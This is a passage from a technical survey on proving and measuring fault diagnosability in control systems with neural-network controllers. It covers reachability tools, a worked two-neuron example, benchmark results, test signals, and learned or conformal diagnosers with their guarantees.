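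Such monitors can do well in simulation and poorly on a real robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) scores monitors by how often they rate a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one; guessing would score 0.5. With equally small amounts of data, its monitor had median scores of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but only 0.70 and 0.60 on two real tasks, which is too close to guessing to be reliable. Another version gave earlier warnings in two sets of simulated tasks, but 29 to 38 per cent of its alarms came before the failure had begun. Some of those may have been good predictions, but a diagnoser in the strict sense would never raise an alarm before a failure begins.

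Other methods start from a known failure. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) define a failure as any violation of the specification and look for the causes of failures in a car that a neural network steers to avoid collisions. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) extends this approach to consider how much the scenario would have had to change to alter the outcome.

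The cause may also lie in the training data. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a controller's failures back to the examples it learned from. It was tested on a heating and ventilation system with 10 per cent of the training data corrupted. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.92 at picking out the corrupted examples, while the standard method scored 0.50. An engineer can then remove the bad examples and retrain the network, but the new weights will need a new proof.

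## Can a system with a neural-network controller be proved diagnosable?

Proving that a system with a small neural-network controller is diagnosable looks feasible, but nobody appears to have published such a proof. Zhong and colleagues reduced diagnosability to a safety problem on two copies of a system, and existing tools can already check the safety of single systems that contain a neural network. These results suggest that such tools could be applied to the two-copy problem, but this is an inference rather than an established method.

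The closest published work compares two runs for purposes other than proving diagnosability. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) joins a neural network to a copy of itself to prove, for example, that similar inputs always receive the same classification. It checks only the network, without a plant. *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates* (2021) pairs a whole control system with itself to test whether secret information about the system stays hidden.

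### Two copies of the closed loop

The plant and its controller together form a *closed loop*, in which each feeds the other. If the plant follows x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), the sensors give y = h(x), and the network computes the command u = π(y), then the loop follows

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(h(x(k))))

To check this loop for δ-approximate K-diagnosability, a tool runs two copies of it, each with its own copy of the network. The first copy may become faulty at any step, and the second stays normal. The proof has to show that their outputs must differ by more than δ at some step no later than K steps after the fault.

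A barrier certificate could prove that the system is diagnosable, but the sum-of-squares method for finding one works only with polynomials, and many networks use the function ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Counterexample-guided synthesis isn't limited to polynomials, but its solver has to search through both copies of the network.

Including the network in the proof matters because few plants are diagnosable under the original definition, which allows the two runs to have any inputs. If zero is an allowed command, for example, a healthy actuator that receives only zeros behaves exactly like one that has stopped responding. A plant that does meet the definition stays diagnosable under every controller whose commands remain in the allowed range, because a controller can only remove runs. The proof would therefore still hold if the network were retrained.

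### A controller with two neurons

A very small loop shows what the check involves. The plant is

x(k+1) = x(k) + m·u(k)

where m is the strength of the actuator. A healthy actuator has m = 1, and the fault sets m to 0 permanently. The network has two hidden neurons:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

The first neuron responds to positive x and the second to negative x, so together they give u = −0.5x. The healthy loop therefore halves x at every step, while a faulty one leaves x unchanged. Suppose that x starts between 1 and 2 and that δ = 0.4. The network receives the exact value of x. The diagnoser measures x with its own sensor, which has an error of up to 0.2, and has no log of the commands.

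| Step | Healthy run | Fault at step 0 | Fault at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.25 |

The diagnoser can always detect a fault that occurs at step 0 within K = 2 steps. At step 2, the faulty x is still at least 1 and every healthy x has fallen to 0.5 or less, so they differ by at least 0.5. One step is not always enough, because a faulty run that starts at x = 1 and a healthy run that starts at x = 1.3 differ by 0.3 at step 0 and by only 0.35 at step 1.

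A fault at step 2 can remain undetected forever. If x starts at 1, the fault freezes it at 0.25. The healthy run from the same start approaches zero, so the two runs always differ by less than 0.25. This pair of runs shows that the loop is not diagnosable for any K.

Detection also depends on when the fault occurs. The diagnoser takes up to three steps to detect a fault that occurs at step 1. It can detect a fault that occurs at step 2 only if x started above 1.6, and the detection delay grows without limit as the starting value approaches 1.6. It can never detect a fault that occurs at step 3 or later. A better sensor only moves this limit to a later step. With δ = 0.01, the diagnoser can never detect a fault that occurs at step 8 or later.

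### Bounding what the network can do

These results took a few lines of arithmetic because the network simplifies to u = −0.5x. For a larger network, a tool has to compute a *reachable set*, which contains every state the loop can reach. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) defines it for one step: from a set X of current states, a loop can reach

R(X) = { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ X }

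Tools usually compute a larger set that contains R(X), because the exact one is too complicated. How much larger depends on what the method remembers. The simplest method keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. If x is between 1 and 2, the command is between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a next x between 0 and 1.5, although the true range is 0.5 to 1. The method has forgotten that the strongest command occurs only with the largest x. The error grows at every step:

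| Step | True range of healthy x | Range from simple intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.875 |

An engineer can use the true ranges to prove that a fault at step 0 is detectable by K = 2. The check is inconclusive with the simple intervals because the healthy range at step 2 overlaps the faulty range of 1 to 2.

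NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, avoids this loss by using *star sets*. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q

where c is a centre, the v's are directions, and the inequalities limit the coefficients α. In the example, x = 1.5 + 0.5α with α between −1 and 1. The first neuron is positive throughout this range and the second is zero, so the command is −0.75 − 0.25α. Adding it to x gives 0.75 + 0.25α, which is exactly the true range of 0.5 to 1. Because x and the command share the same α, the tool keeps track of which command goes with which state.

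The difficulty comes when a neuron is on for part of the set and off for the rest. An exact method splits the set in two at that point, so 20 such neurons can produce about a million pieces. An approximate method keeps one set but allows a range of outputs for the same input. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 2, for example, a common approximation allows any output from 0 to 0.67 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0.

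Tumlin and colleagues compared the two methods on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. On 20 instances of one safety property, the exact method settled 11 and reached the 15-minute limit on the other 9. The approximate method settled 13, returned "unknown" for the other 7, and took 0.7 seconds on average. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) notes that NNV's exact analysis can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property.

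*Verisig* (2018) handles smooth networks by turning them into hybrid automata. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is the solution of a simple differential equation. A neuron can therefore become a continuous variable that starts at ½ and follows

ż = x·z(1 − z)

for one unit of artificial time, after which z = σ(x). The network and the plant then form one hybrid automaton, which existing tools can analyse. In principle, the earlier methods for checking the diagnosability of hybrid automata apply to it too, although every layer adds many continuous variables.

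For a physical plant whose state changes between commands, the usual procedure alternates between analyzing the network and analyzing the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) first bounds the network's command over the current set of states, then computes which states the plant can reach while that command stays constant, and repeats both steps for the next command. Like star sets, its bounds express the command as a function of the state.

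### Why a failed check proves nothing

Like any other abstraction, an enlarged reachable set can prove diagnosability but not refute it, because a matching pair of runs may exist only in the enlarged set. Failing to find a barrier certificate is also inconclusive, as *Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) notes for opacity.

To refute diagnosability, an engineer needs two actual runs, such as the ones that start at 1 in the example. A search by simulation may find them, but rounding errors could make a simulated pair slightly wrong. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, handles this problem in ordinary safety checks by simulating random runs and, if one violates the requirement, computing a reachable set around that run to confirm the violation. The same procedure would suit a pair of runs.

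### What current tools can handle

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Every problem concerned a single copy of the control loop over a limited time, and none concerned diagnosability.

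The table gives the times in which three of the tools proved some of the requirements:

| Problem | Plant variables | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| the same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
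| quadrotor reaching a height | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

These differences depend on how the network was trained as well as on its size. The two robot controllers have the same number of neurons, but CORA verified one about 180 times faster than the other. The controller that was faster to verify had been trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made its behaviour easier to bound. An engineer who wants a diagnosability proof could therefore choose a training method that makes the controller easier to verify.

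The verification tools failed on the harder problems because their bounds were loose, not because the controllers had known faults. CORA's simulations of the docking spacecraft looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the problem's difficulty to its nonlinear safety limit, which makes the permitted speed depend on distance. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only when the ranges of six starting values were each made a hundred times narrower, which left one part in 10¹² of the original starting set.

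Frequent commands also make verification harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten-second test, and each can add to the error. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width.

The model must also match the timing of the real controller. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at intervals. In that model, a pendulum controller failed its requirement, although the other three tools had proved that it meets the requirement when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A proof of diagnosability would also depend on this timing.

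Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mainly in speed. JuliaReach cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14, but the returning tools settled essentially the same problems as the year before.

### The cost of a second copy and an unknown fault time

A diagnosability check is harder than these problems because it has twice as many variables and the fault can occur at any time. The quadrotor gives a rough idea of how long a check could take. CROWN-Reach divided its starting states into 1,024 cells and took 58 minutes to check them all. With two copies of the system, there are about a million pairs of cells. At the same rate, checking every pair would take 41 days for one fault time and more than five years for all 50 control steps in the test. CORA completed the same single-copy proof in 33 seconds, which suggests that better bounds could greatly reduce these times.

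A tool can also reduce computation by finding the reachable sets of healthy and faulty cells separately and comparing them afterwards, because the two copies never influence each other. For the quadrotor, this requires one healthy computation and up to 50 faulty ones, which would take about two days at CROWN-Reach's speed. This estimate assumes that faulty runs are no harder to bound than healthy ones, which may be optimistic for an aircraft that has lost a motor.

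Dividing the states into cells also makes the result more precise. In the two-neuron example, suppose the fault occurs at step 1. If a tool treats all starting values as one set, then at step 4 the faulty x may be as low as 0.5 and the healthy x as high as 0.125. That gap of 0.375 is too small to prove detection within three steps. But a healthy run that started near 2 would already have looked different from this faulty run at step 0. With 20 cells, each 0.05 wide, the tool can discard such pairs at the start. The smallest remaining gap at step 4 is then about 0.406, which proves detection by K = 3.

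Checking fault times one by one covers only a limited period, such as the first five seconds of flight. To cover later faults, an engineer can look for an *invariant set*, which the healthy loop never leaves once inside. The check then starts both copies anywhere in this set with outputs within δ of each other, lets the fault occur immediately, and follows them for K steps. If the check succeeds, the proof holds for every fault time. The check may fail even for a diagnosable system, because the set can include pairs of states that no two runs with matching histories would reach.

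To model a fault in the network's own hardware, the first copy must have changed weights. NNV3 can compute reachable sets for a range of weights. In tests on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues allowed each weight in one layer to vary by 0.2 per cent of that layer's range. NNV3 proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The method suits small rounding errors better than a flipped bit that turns 5 into −123, because a range wide enough to include such a jump would make the reachable set very large.

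None of these methods is close to handling the largest networks. Zheng and colleagues describe severe limits on applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models. They recommend a design in which a monitor can switch from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one. A diagnosability proof might likewise cover only the simple controller, which could take over periodically to test the actuators.

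### Networks that imitate a known controller

An engineer can avoid part of this analysis if the network imitates a controller that is easier to reason about. Suppose the network's command always stays within ε of the original controller's command. The loop with the network then behaves like the original loop with a disturbance of at most ε added to each command. If the original loop is diagnosable under every such disturbance, the loop with the network is too.

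In the two-neuron example, consider any network whose command stays within ε of −0.5x. After two steps, x is at most 0.5 + 1.5ε if the system is healthy, and at least 1 if a fault froze it at step 0. These values differ by more than 0.4 if ε is less than about 0.067. The same proof therefore covers every network that meets this limit, including retrained ones, but only for a fault at step 0.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, show how to construct a network with such a limit. The original controller κ chooses each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next few steps, which is slow. The network learns from examples of its commands. At any state x with a nearby training example x*, the difference between the two controllers is at most

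(L_κ + L_N)·‖x − x*‖ + ε_D

where ε_D is the largest error on the training examples, and L_κ and L_N limit how fast the two controllers' commands can change as the state changes. If the examples are close enough together, this bound holds between them as well.

Their main test is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations. They set ε = 0.05 and ε_D = 0.01, with L_κ = 3.15 and L_N = 3.5. Every state must then have an example within

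(0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006

which took 6.4 million examples. The resulting network computes a command in 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the original. The largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was 0.00086, far below the limit of 0.05.

The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With the same spacing and similar ranges, a system with 12 variables would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ examples. The certificate is also not a full guarantee, because Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_κ numerically at 10,000 points, and the controller could change faster somewhere between them. The bound also requires each state and its nearby example to lie in a region where the original controller varies smoothly, and having enough examples does not ensure this.

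The certificate covers only the states in which the original controller works properly, which is a further problem for proving diagnosability. A serious fault can push the plant outside that region, where the network's commands may be quite different from the original's. The bound then holds only for the healthy copy, so the engineer has to analyse the network itself for the states outside the region.

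*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) uses the relation in the opposite direction, computing reachable sets for the loop with the network and enlarging them to cover the loop with the original controller. It assumes a bound on the network's error, whereas Alsmeier and colleagues try to construct one.

### Good control hides faults

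The fault in the two-neuron example would still be hidden if the network were replaced with the formula u = −0.5x, which produces exactly the same runs. A regulator brings a quantity to its target and keeps it there. Once the quantity reaches its target, the regulator's commands are close to zero, so an actuator that has stopped working behaves almost the same as one that still works.

Feedback can also hide a fault that would otherwise be obvious. Suppose that a leak adds 0.1 to x at every step. Without control, x would rise steadily, and the diagnoser would detect the leak within nine steps. With u = −0.5x, a loop at rest settles at x = 0.2 instead, within 0.4 of the healthy value of zero, so the leak stays hidden. The stronger rule u = −x leaves x at only 0.1, which is even less evidence of the leak. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013)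 makes the general point that feedback weakens the effect of a fault, which makes the fault harder to detect.

Some controllers also add up past errors and correct for them, which would return x all the way to zero. The leak would then show only briefly, while the controller was adjusting. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) distinguishes such faults from *strongly detectable* ones, whose effect on the monitoring signal lasts as long as the fault does.

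A log of the commands can recover some of this evidence. In the leak example, the commands settle at −0.1 instead of zero. For the dead actuator, an exact log would contain the same command, −0.125, at every step, whereas a working actuator would have made the command shrink. The log helps here because the network in the example receives x exactly. If the network and the diagnoser share one sensor with an error of up to 0.2, an actuator that dies when x is 0.2 or less can go undetected, because the sensor may then read zero forever and the network would issue no commands that could reveal the fault.

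### Adding a test signal

The engineer can reveal the fault by adding a test signal that a working actuator would respond to. Suppose that x started at 1, the actuator failed at step 2, and the engineer adds 1 to the command at step 5. One step later, a healthy x would have jumped from 0.03 to about 1.02, while the faulty one would still be 0.25, a gap of 0.77. The diagnoser must use that reading, because the network immediately starts to correct the disturbance. After another step, a healthy x would have fallen to 0.51, and the gap would be only 0.26.

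Repeating the test makes the whole loop diagnosable. If the engineer adds 1 to every tenth command, the diagnoser can detect every fault within ten steps of its occurrence. The diagnoser must know the schedule so that it can compare the readings with healthy runs that received the same test. In this example, the added amount must be more than about 0.8 (twice δ), since the frozen x may already be 0.4 above the healthy one. The drawback is that the test makes x jump to about 1 every ten steps, and the regulator is meant to prevent such jumps.

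*Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) gives a larger example with a conventional controller. In its simulation, no diagnoser could reliably identify the correct model from normal operation. Adding a signal with limited energy allowed reliable identification after 400 time steps while disturbing the system as little as possible.

Such a signal is a *separating input* if no two of the candidate models can produce the same output while it is applied. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (2020) states this condition as a requirement that, for any two models i and j, the sets of possible outputs Yᵢ and Yⱼ have no point in common. *ZETA* (2025), a software library, searches for such inputs by solving an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

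ZETA's method applies only to linear models, and a loop with a neural network is generally nonlinear. An engineer could still choose a test signal by simulation, add it to the commands in both copies of the neural loop, and compute their reachable sets. If the two sets of outputs are more than δ apart at some step after the test, the signal reveals the fault from every starting state covered by the check.

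## What guarantee remains when the model or the diagnoser is learned from data?

The proofs so far assume a hand-written model or a neural network with known weights. Often an engineer has only recordings of the machine. The engineer can use a program to learn a model from the recordings and run the usual diagnosability check on it, or skip the model and train a neural network to act as the diagnoser. Either way the guarantee is weaker, because diagnosability depends on all the machine's possible behaviors, and the recordings may not include them all.

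### A missing transition

A program can learn an automaton from logs by finding a small automaton that reproduces them. It can also learn one from queries, by choosing input sequences and recording the machine's responses. Queries can uncover behaviour that normal operation rarely produces. But a hidden fault is not an input the program can choose, so it records faulty behaviour only if engineers break the machine on purpose or a part happens to fail during recording.

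Suppose a program learns a model of the small valve with a flow sensor from a log of 10,000 healthy cycles and some recordings of a jammed valve. About once in 100,000 cycles, the real controller cancels an opening before any water flows. This transition makes the jam undiagnosable, as described earlier. The log has a 90 per cent chance of containing no cancellation. In that case, the learned model lacks the transition, and the twin-plant test wrongly shows that the jam is diagnosable within two events.

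A longer log reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If N independent cycles contain no cancellation, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that cancellations occur in fewer than about 3/N of cycles. After 300,000 such cycles, that limit is one in 100,000. A worst-case proof requires a rate of exactly zero, which no finite log can establish.

The learned model may still be useful. A diagnoser built from it would raise a false alarm about once in 100,000 cycles, which many operators would accept.

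### Probably approximately correct

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee makes this kind of confidence precise. Under it, with high probability ("probably"), what the program learned is wrong on at most a small fraction of new examples ("approximately correct"). The probability is below one because the training sample may be unrepresentative. The guarantee holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Even then, what the program learned can be wrong about a rare transition every time and still meet the guarantee.

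Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, apply the idea to an unknown *Mealy machine*, an automaton that produces an output for every input. Their program learns which input sequences of a fixed length end in a safe state. It draws L random safe sequences, then uses queries to find which inputs in each sequence make no difference to safety. If x sequences are safe in total, the theorem requires

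L ≥ 2h(x + ln h)

With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned set then contains no unsafe sequence and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the safe ones.

The test case is a car that can steer left, right or straight at each step. In one version, a car that has left its lane never returns. With 1,000 samples, the results were:

| Steps | Possible sequences | Safe sequences | Safe sequences learned | Confidence |
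|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 17 | 17 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 81 | 41 | 41 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 243 | 99 | 99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 8,119 | 952 | 0.00 |

The third column comes from counting paths in the car's model. At ten steps, the program estimates a 2 per cent probability of staying safe, but the true probability is 14 per cent. The estimate has a confidence of zero, which correctly indicates that the engineer should not trust it.

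In the first three rows, the program drew more samples than there are sequences, so an engineer could have tried every sequence and been certain. By the formula, sampling takes less work than trying them all only if fewer than about one sequence in 2h is safe, which is one in 40 at 95 per cent confidence.

The guarantee also covers safety over a fixed number of steps, but a proof of diagnosability must cover runs of any length. Plambeck and colleagues write that engineers do not use learned automata to verify safety, partly because the automata are not guaranteed to be correct in practice.

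### A neural diagnoser with a stability proof

*Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (Ghanipoor, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for neural networks used to detect errors in sensor readings, but the guarantee is weaker than certain detection within a bound.

Each sensor has its own *recurrent* network, which keeps an internal state z and updates it at every step. Training needs recordings of only the healthy system. A program adds an artificial error f to one sensor's readings, and training adjusts that sensor's network until its output r matches f. If the sensor is healthy, r should be close to zero.

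The stability condition is that the update rule a brings any two internal states closer together:

|a(z, v) − a(z′, v)| ≤ ρ |z − z′|, with ρ < 1

where v contains the current commands and readings, and the distance may weight some parts of the state more than others. The network therefore gradually forgets its starting state. With ρ = 0.9, less than 1 per cent of an initial difference remains after 44 steps. The network's design builds this condition in, so it holds whatever weights the training finds.

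The theorem then compares the network's output in a faulty run and a healthy run:

‖r_faulty − r_healthy‖ ≤ √(β/q) · ‖f‖, if the fault is in the network's own sensor

‖r_faulty − r_healthy‖ ≤ √(γ/q) · ‖f‖, if the faults are in other sensors

Here ‖·‖ measures the total size of a signal over the run, and the engineer chooses β, γ and q. If q is 100 times γ, a fault in another sensor can change the output by at most a tenth of the fault's size. This helps identify the faulty sensor.

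The first inequality sets only an upper limit on the response, so it does not guarantee detection. Even a network that always outputs zero satisfies it. Ghanipoor and colleagues call it a necessary condition for sensitivity and leave a sufficient one to future work. The theorem also sets no limit on r in a healthy run, so it does not rule out false alarms.

The proof assumes that the two runs differ only in the faulty readings. In a closed loop, a controller would react to a false reading, which would change the commands and then the other readings, so the second inequality would no longer hold as stated. The theorem also allows a strong response to changed commands, which have the same factor β as the network's own sensor.

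The test used a simulated vehicle rolling from side to side on its suspension, with no controller in the loop. Over 1,000 test sets, the average error in estimating the fault was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the two sensors that developed faults. The artificial faults peaked at no more than 0.1 and could be as small as 0.01. The networks therefore tracked large faults well, but their error was close to the size of the smallest faults. The study did not include a rule for raising an alarm, so it gives no detection rate.

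### Results on industrial benchmarks

Other learned diagnosers come with measured error rates instead of theorems. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) starts from the structural method described earlier, which finds groups of equations with one more equation than unknowns. Each group determines which signals a network receives and which one it predicts. The residual is the difference between the prediction and the measurement.

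Several networks make each prediction, and each outputs a mean and a variance. The average variance estimates the noise in the signal. The spread of the means shows how unfamiliar the situation is, because networks trained on the same data tend to disagree where those data are sparse. The diagnoser applies two rules:

1. If the networks disagree too much, it draws no conclusion.
2. Otherwise, it raises an alarm if the residual exceeds 2.576 standard deviations, which would give false alarms 1 per cent of the time if the errors followed a normal distribution.

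The table compares this method with a fixed threshold and no check for unfamiliar situations:

| System | False alarms, fixed | False alarms, new | Missed, fixed | Missed, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two water tanks (simulated) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 50.9% |
| petrol engine on a test bench | 2.5% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

These are percentages of individual samples, so a fault missed in half of the samples may still trigger an alarm soon after it occurs. But false alarms in 0.5 per cent of samples could be too many for a machine that produces several samples a second.

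In all three systems, the method reduces false alarms but misses more faults. One reason for the additional missed faults, which Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, is that a fault can itself push the machine into an unfamiliar state, where the diagnoser gives no diagnosis.

Isolation also improved. The paper's measure of how often the diagnosis wrongly excludes a possible fault fell from 4.2 to 1.1 per cent for the tanks, from 6.2 to 2.9 per cent for the truck and from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent for the engine. Part of this gain is an artefact, because the measure multiplies the wrong exclusions by the detection rate, so it falls when the diagnoser detects fewer faults.

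Steude, Diedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information*, try to identify only which subsystem caused a failure. A network trained on normal operation flags subsystems that behave unusually, and a second program traces the failure back through a graph of how faults can spread. In 100 simulated systems, the final list of possible causes included the true one in 82 and contained nothing else in 30. The network failed to flag the faulty subsystem in 10 systems, and the second program dropped it in 8.

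On recordings of attacks on a real water-treatment testbed, the method named an attacked subsystem in 8 of 11 cases. That is only two more than a program would get right by always naming the first of the plant's six stages, since six of the attacks involved that stage.

### Limiting false alarms

*Conformal* methods can add a limit on false alarms to any detector that gives each reading a score for how unusual it is. The engineer first collects n scores from healthy operation. The *p-value* of a new reading is

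p = (1 + the number of healthy scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and the alarm sounds if p ≤ α. If the new reading is healthy too, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. With 99 healthy scores and α = 1 per cent, the alarm sounds only if the new score is higher than all 99.

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) plots these p-values on a control chart with a line at α, so an operator can read the alarm level directly. α must be very low when readings are frequent. At one reading per second, α = 1 per cent allows 36 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one a day on average requires at least 86,399 healthy scores.

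The ranking argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the scores would not change their joint probability. Wear, weather and changes in workload all break this assumption. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a bound that still holds:

Pr(false alarm) ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

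The weight wᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the i-th old score counts. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if that score and the new one swap places. With 99 scores, all weights equal to 1 and every dᵢ equal to 0.05, the limit rises from a nominal 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

An engineer usually doesn't know these distances, so the bound shows how drift weakens the guarantee but doesn't give a usable number. The method learns weights that favour past periods similar to the present. Lower weights reduce the effective number of scores and raise the smallest p-value the method can produce. A detector that keeps adapting may also start to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

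Even without drift, the limit on false alarms is an average over all readings. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a space launcher, makes this point about conformal methods in general. If a tenth of all readings come from start-up, a 1 per cent limit allows false alarms in 10 per cent of start-up readings, as long as there are none at other times.

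The limit also does not cover missed faults, and a poor detector can satisfy it. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, trained networks on bearing vibrations from one laboratory and tested them on another's. There were four possible conditions, one of them healthy, and the networks chose the correct one only 24 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The conformal method then listed every condition it could not exclude, with at most a 10 per cent chance of leaving out the true one. The lists met the 10 per cent limit but averaged 3.0 to 3.8 of the four conditions.

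Mei and colleagues also claim a 10 per cent limit on false alarms, but their rule reports a fault whenever the list contains at least one. Every list of two or more conditions contains a fault, so the rule would report a fault for most bearings, probably including most healthy ones. The limit holds for a stricter rule that reports a fault only if "healthy" is missing from the list, but with such long lists, that rule would miss many faults.

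### Modules that check one another

The braking car described earlier had no independent measurement of the distance to the obstacle. Many self-driving cars have several, from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) studied how many faulty modules a car can identify by comparing their outputs. They adapted a theory that Preparata, Metze and Chien developed for computers with many processors.

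In this theory, a system is *t-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that at most t are faulty. A healthy module tests others correctly, while a faulty one may give any result. Suppose five modules stand in a ring and each tests the next. Module 5 reports that module 1 is faulty, and all other tests pass. If only one module is faulty, it must be module 1. If two may be faulty, module 2 could be faulty as well, because a faulty module 1 might wrongly pass it. The ring is 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

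A system of n modules is t-diagnosable exactly when three conditions hold:

- n is at least 2t + 1, so healthy modules are in the majority.
- At least t others test each module.
- For every p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The 2020 paper's example, a system of 11 modules that works out a car's position, is only 1-diagnosable. For the three modules that update 100 times a second, comparing outputs across three successive moments raises diagnosability from 1 to 3. However, this count treats a module at each moment as a separate item. A module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults, so the gain applies mainly to brief faults.

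*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tested the idea on Baidu's self-driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. Eighteen tests compared the obstacles reported by camera, lidar, radar and the module that combines them. Each test checked for a missing, misplaced or misclassified obstacle.

How many failures the system can identify depends on how much the engineer trusts the tests. If a test always reports a failure in what it compares, the system is 5-diagnosable. If a test may wrongly pass when everything it compares has failed, the number drops to 3. If a pass can never be trusted, it drops to zero. The paper's deterministic method used this last assumption, so it had no diagnosability guarantee.

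The best method for identifying failures weighted the test results by probability. It correctly classified 93.3 per cent of possible failures as present or absent, compared with 92.4 per cent for a simple rule that attributes the failure to the less reliable sensor. These scores look high because most possible failures are absent at any moment. The probabilistic method found only 67 per cent of the failures that were present, and 85 per cent of the failures it reported were real.

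In one scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera failed to detect it. Radar detected it, and the disagreement raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Ten runs under different light and weather produced no false alarms. But for a few metres, the deer was outside the radar's view and both camera and lidar missed it. The alarm stopped because their outputs agreed.

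Antonante and colleagues also give a PAC-style bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the expected number of mistakes per sample is at most

average in the test data + N √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

for N possible failures and m independent samples. With the study's 16 possible failures and 165 test samples, the second term is about 1.7 mistakes at 95 per cent confidence. The samples were also only 0.3 seconds apart within each run, so they were not independent as the bound requires.

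Later work has moved to real vehicles and to systems with fewer sensors. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes monitors on automated shuttles, arranged according to the dependencies between components. When engineers caused a failure, the framework ignored errors in components that depended on the failed one, which helped it find the source.

Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, object that redundant sensors can be costly. Their method predicts what simple checks, such as counting the landmarks visible in an image, would show under each suspected fault. It then chooses movements that make those predictions differ, much as the test signals described earlier do. In the paper's example, a space robot turns to find out whether its camera is damaged or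 facing a poor view. The method assumes only one fault is present at a time.

### What each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | Missed faults | False alarms | What it depends on |
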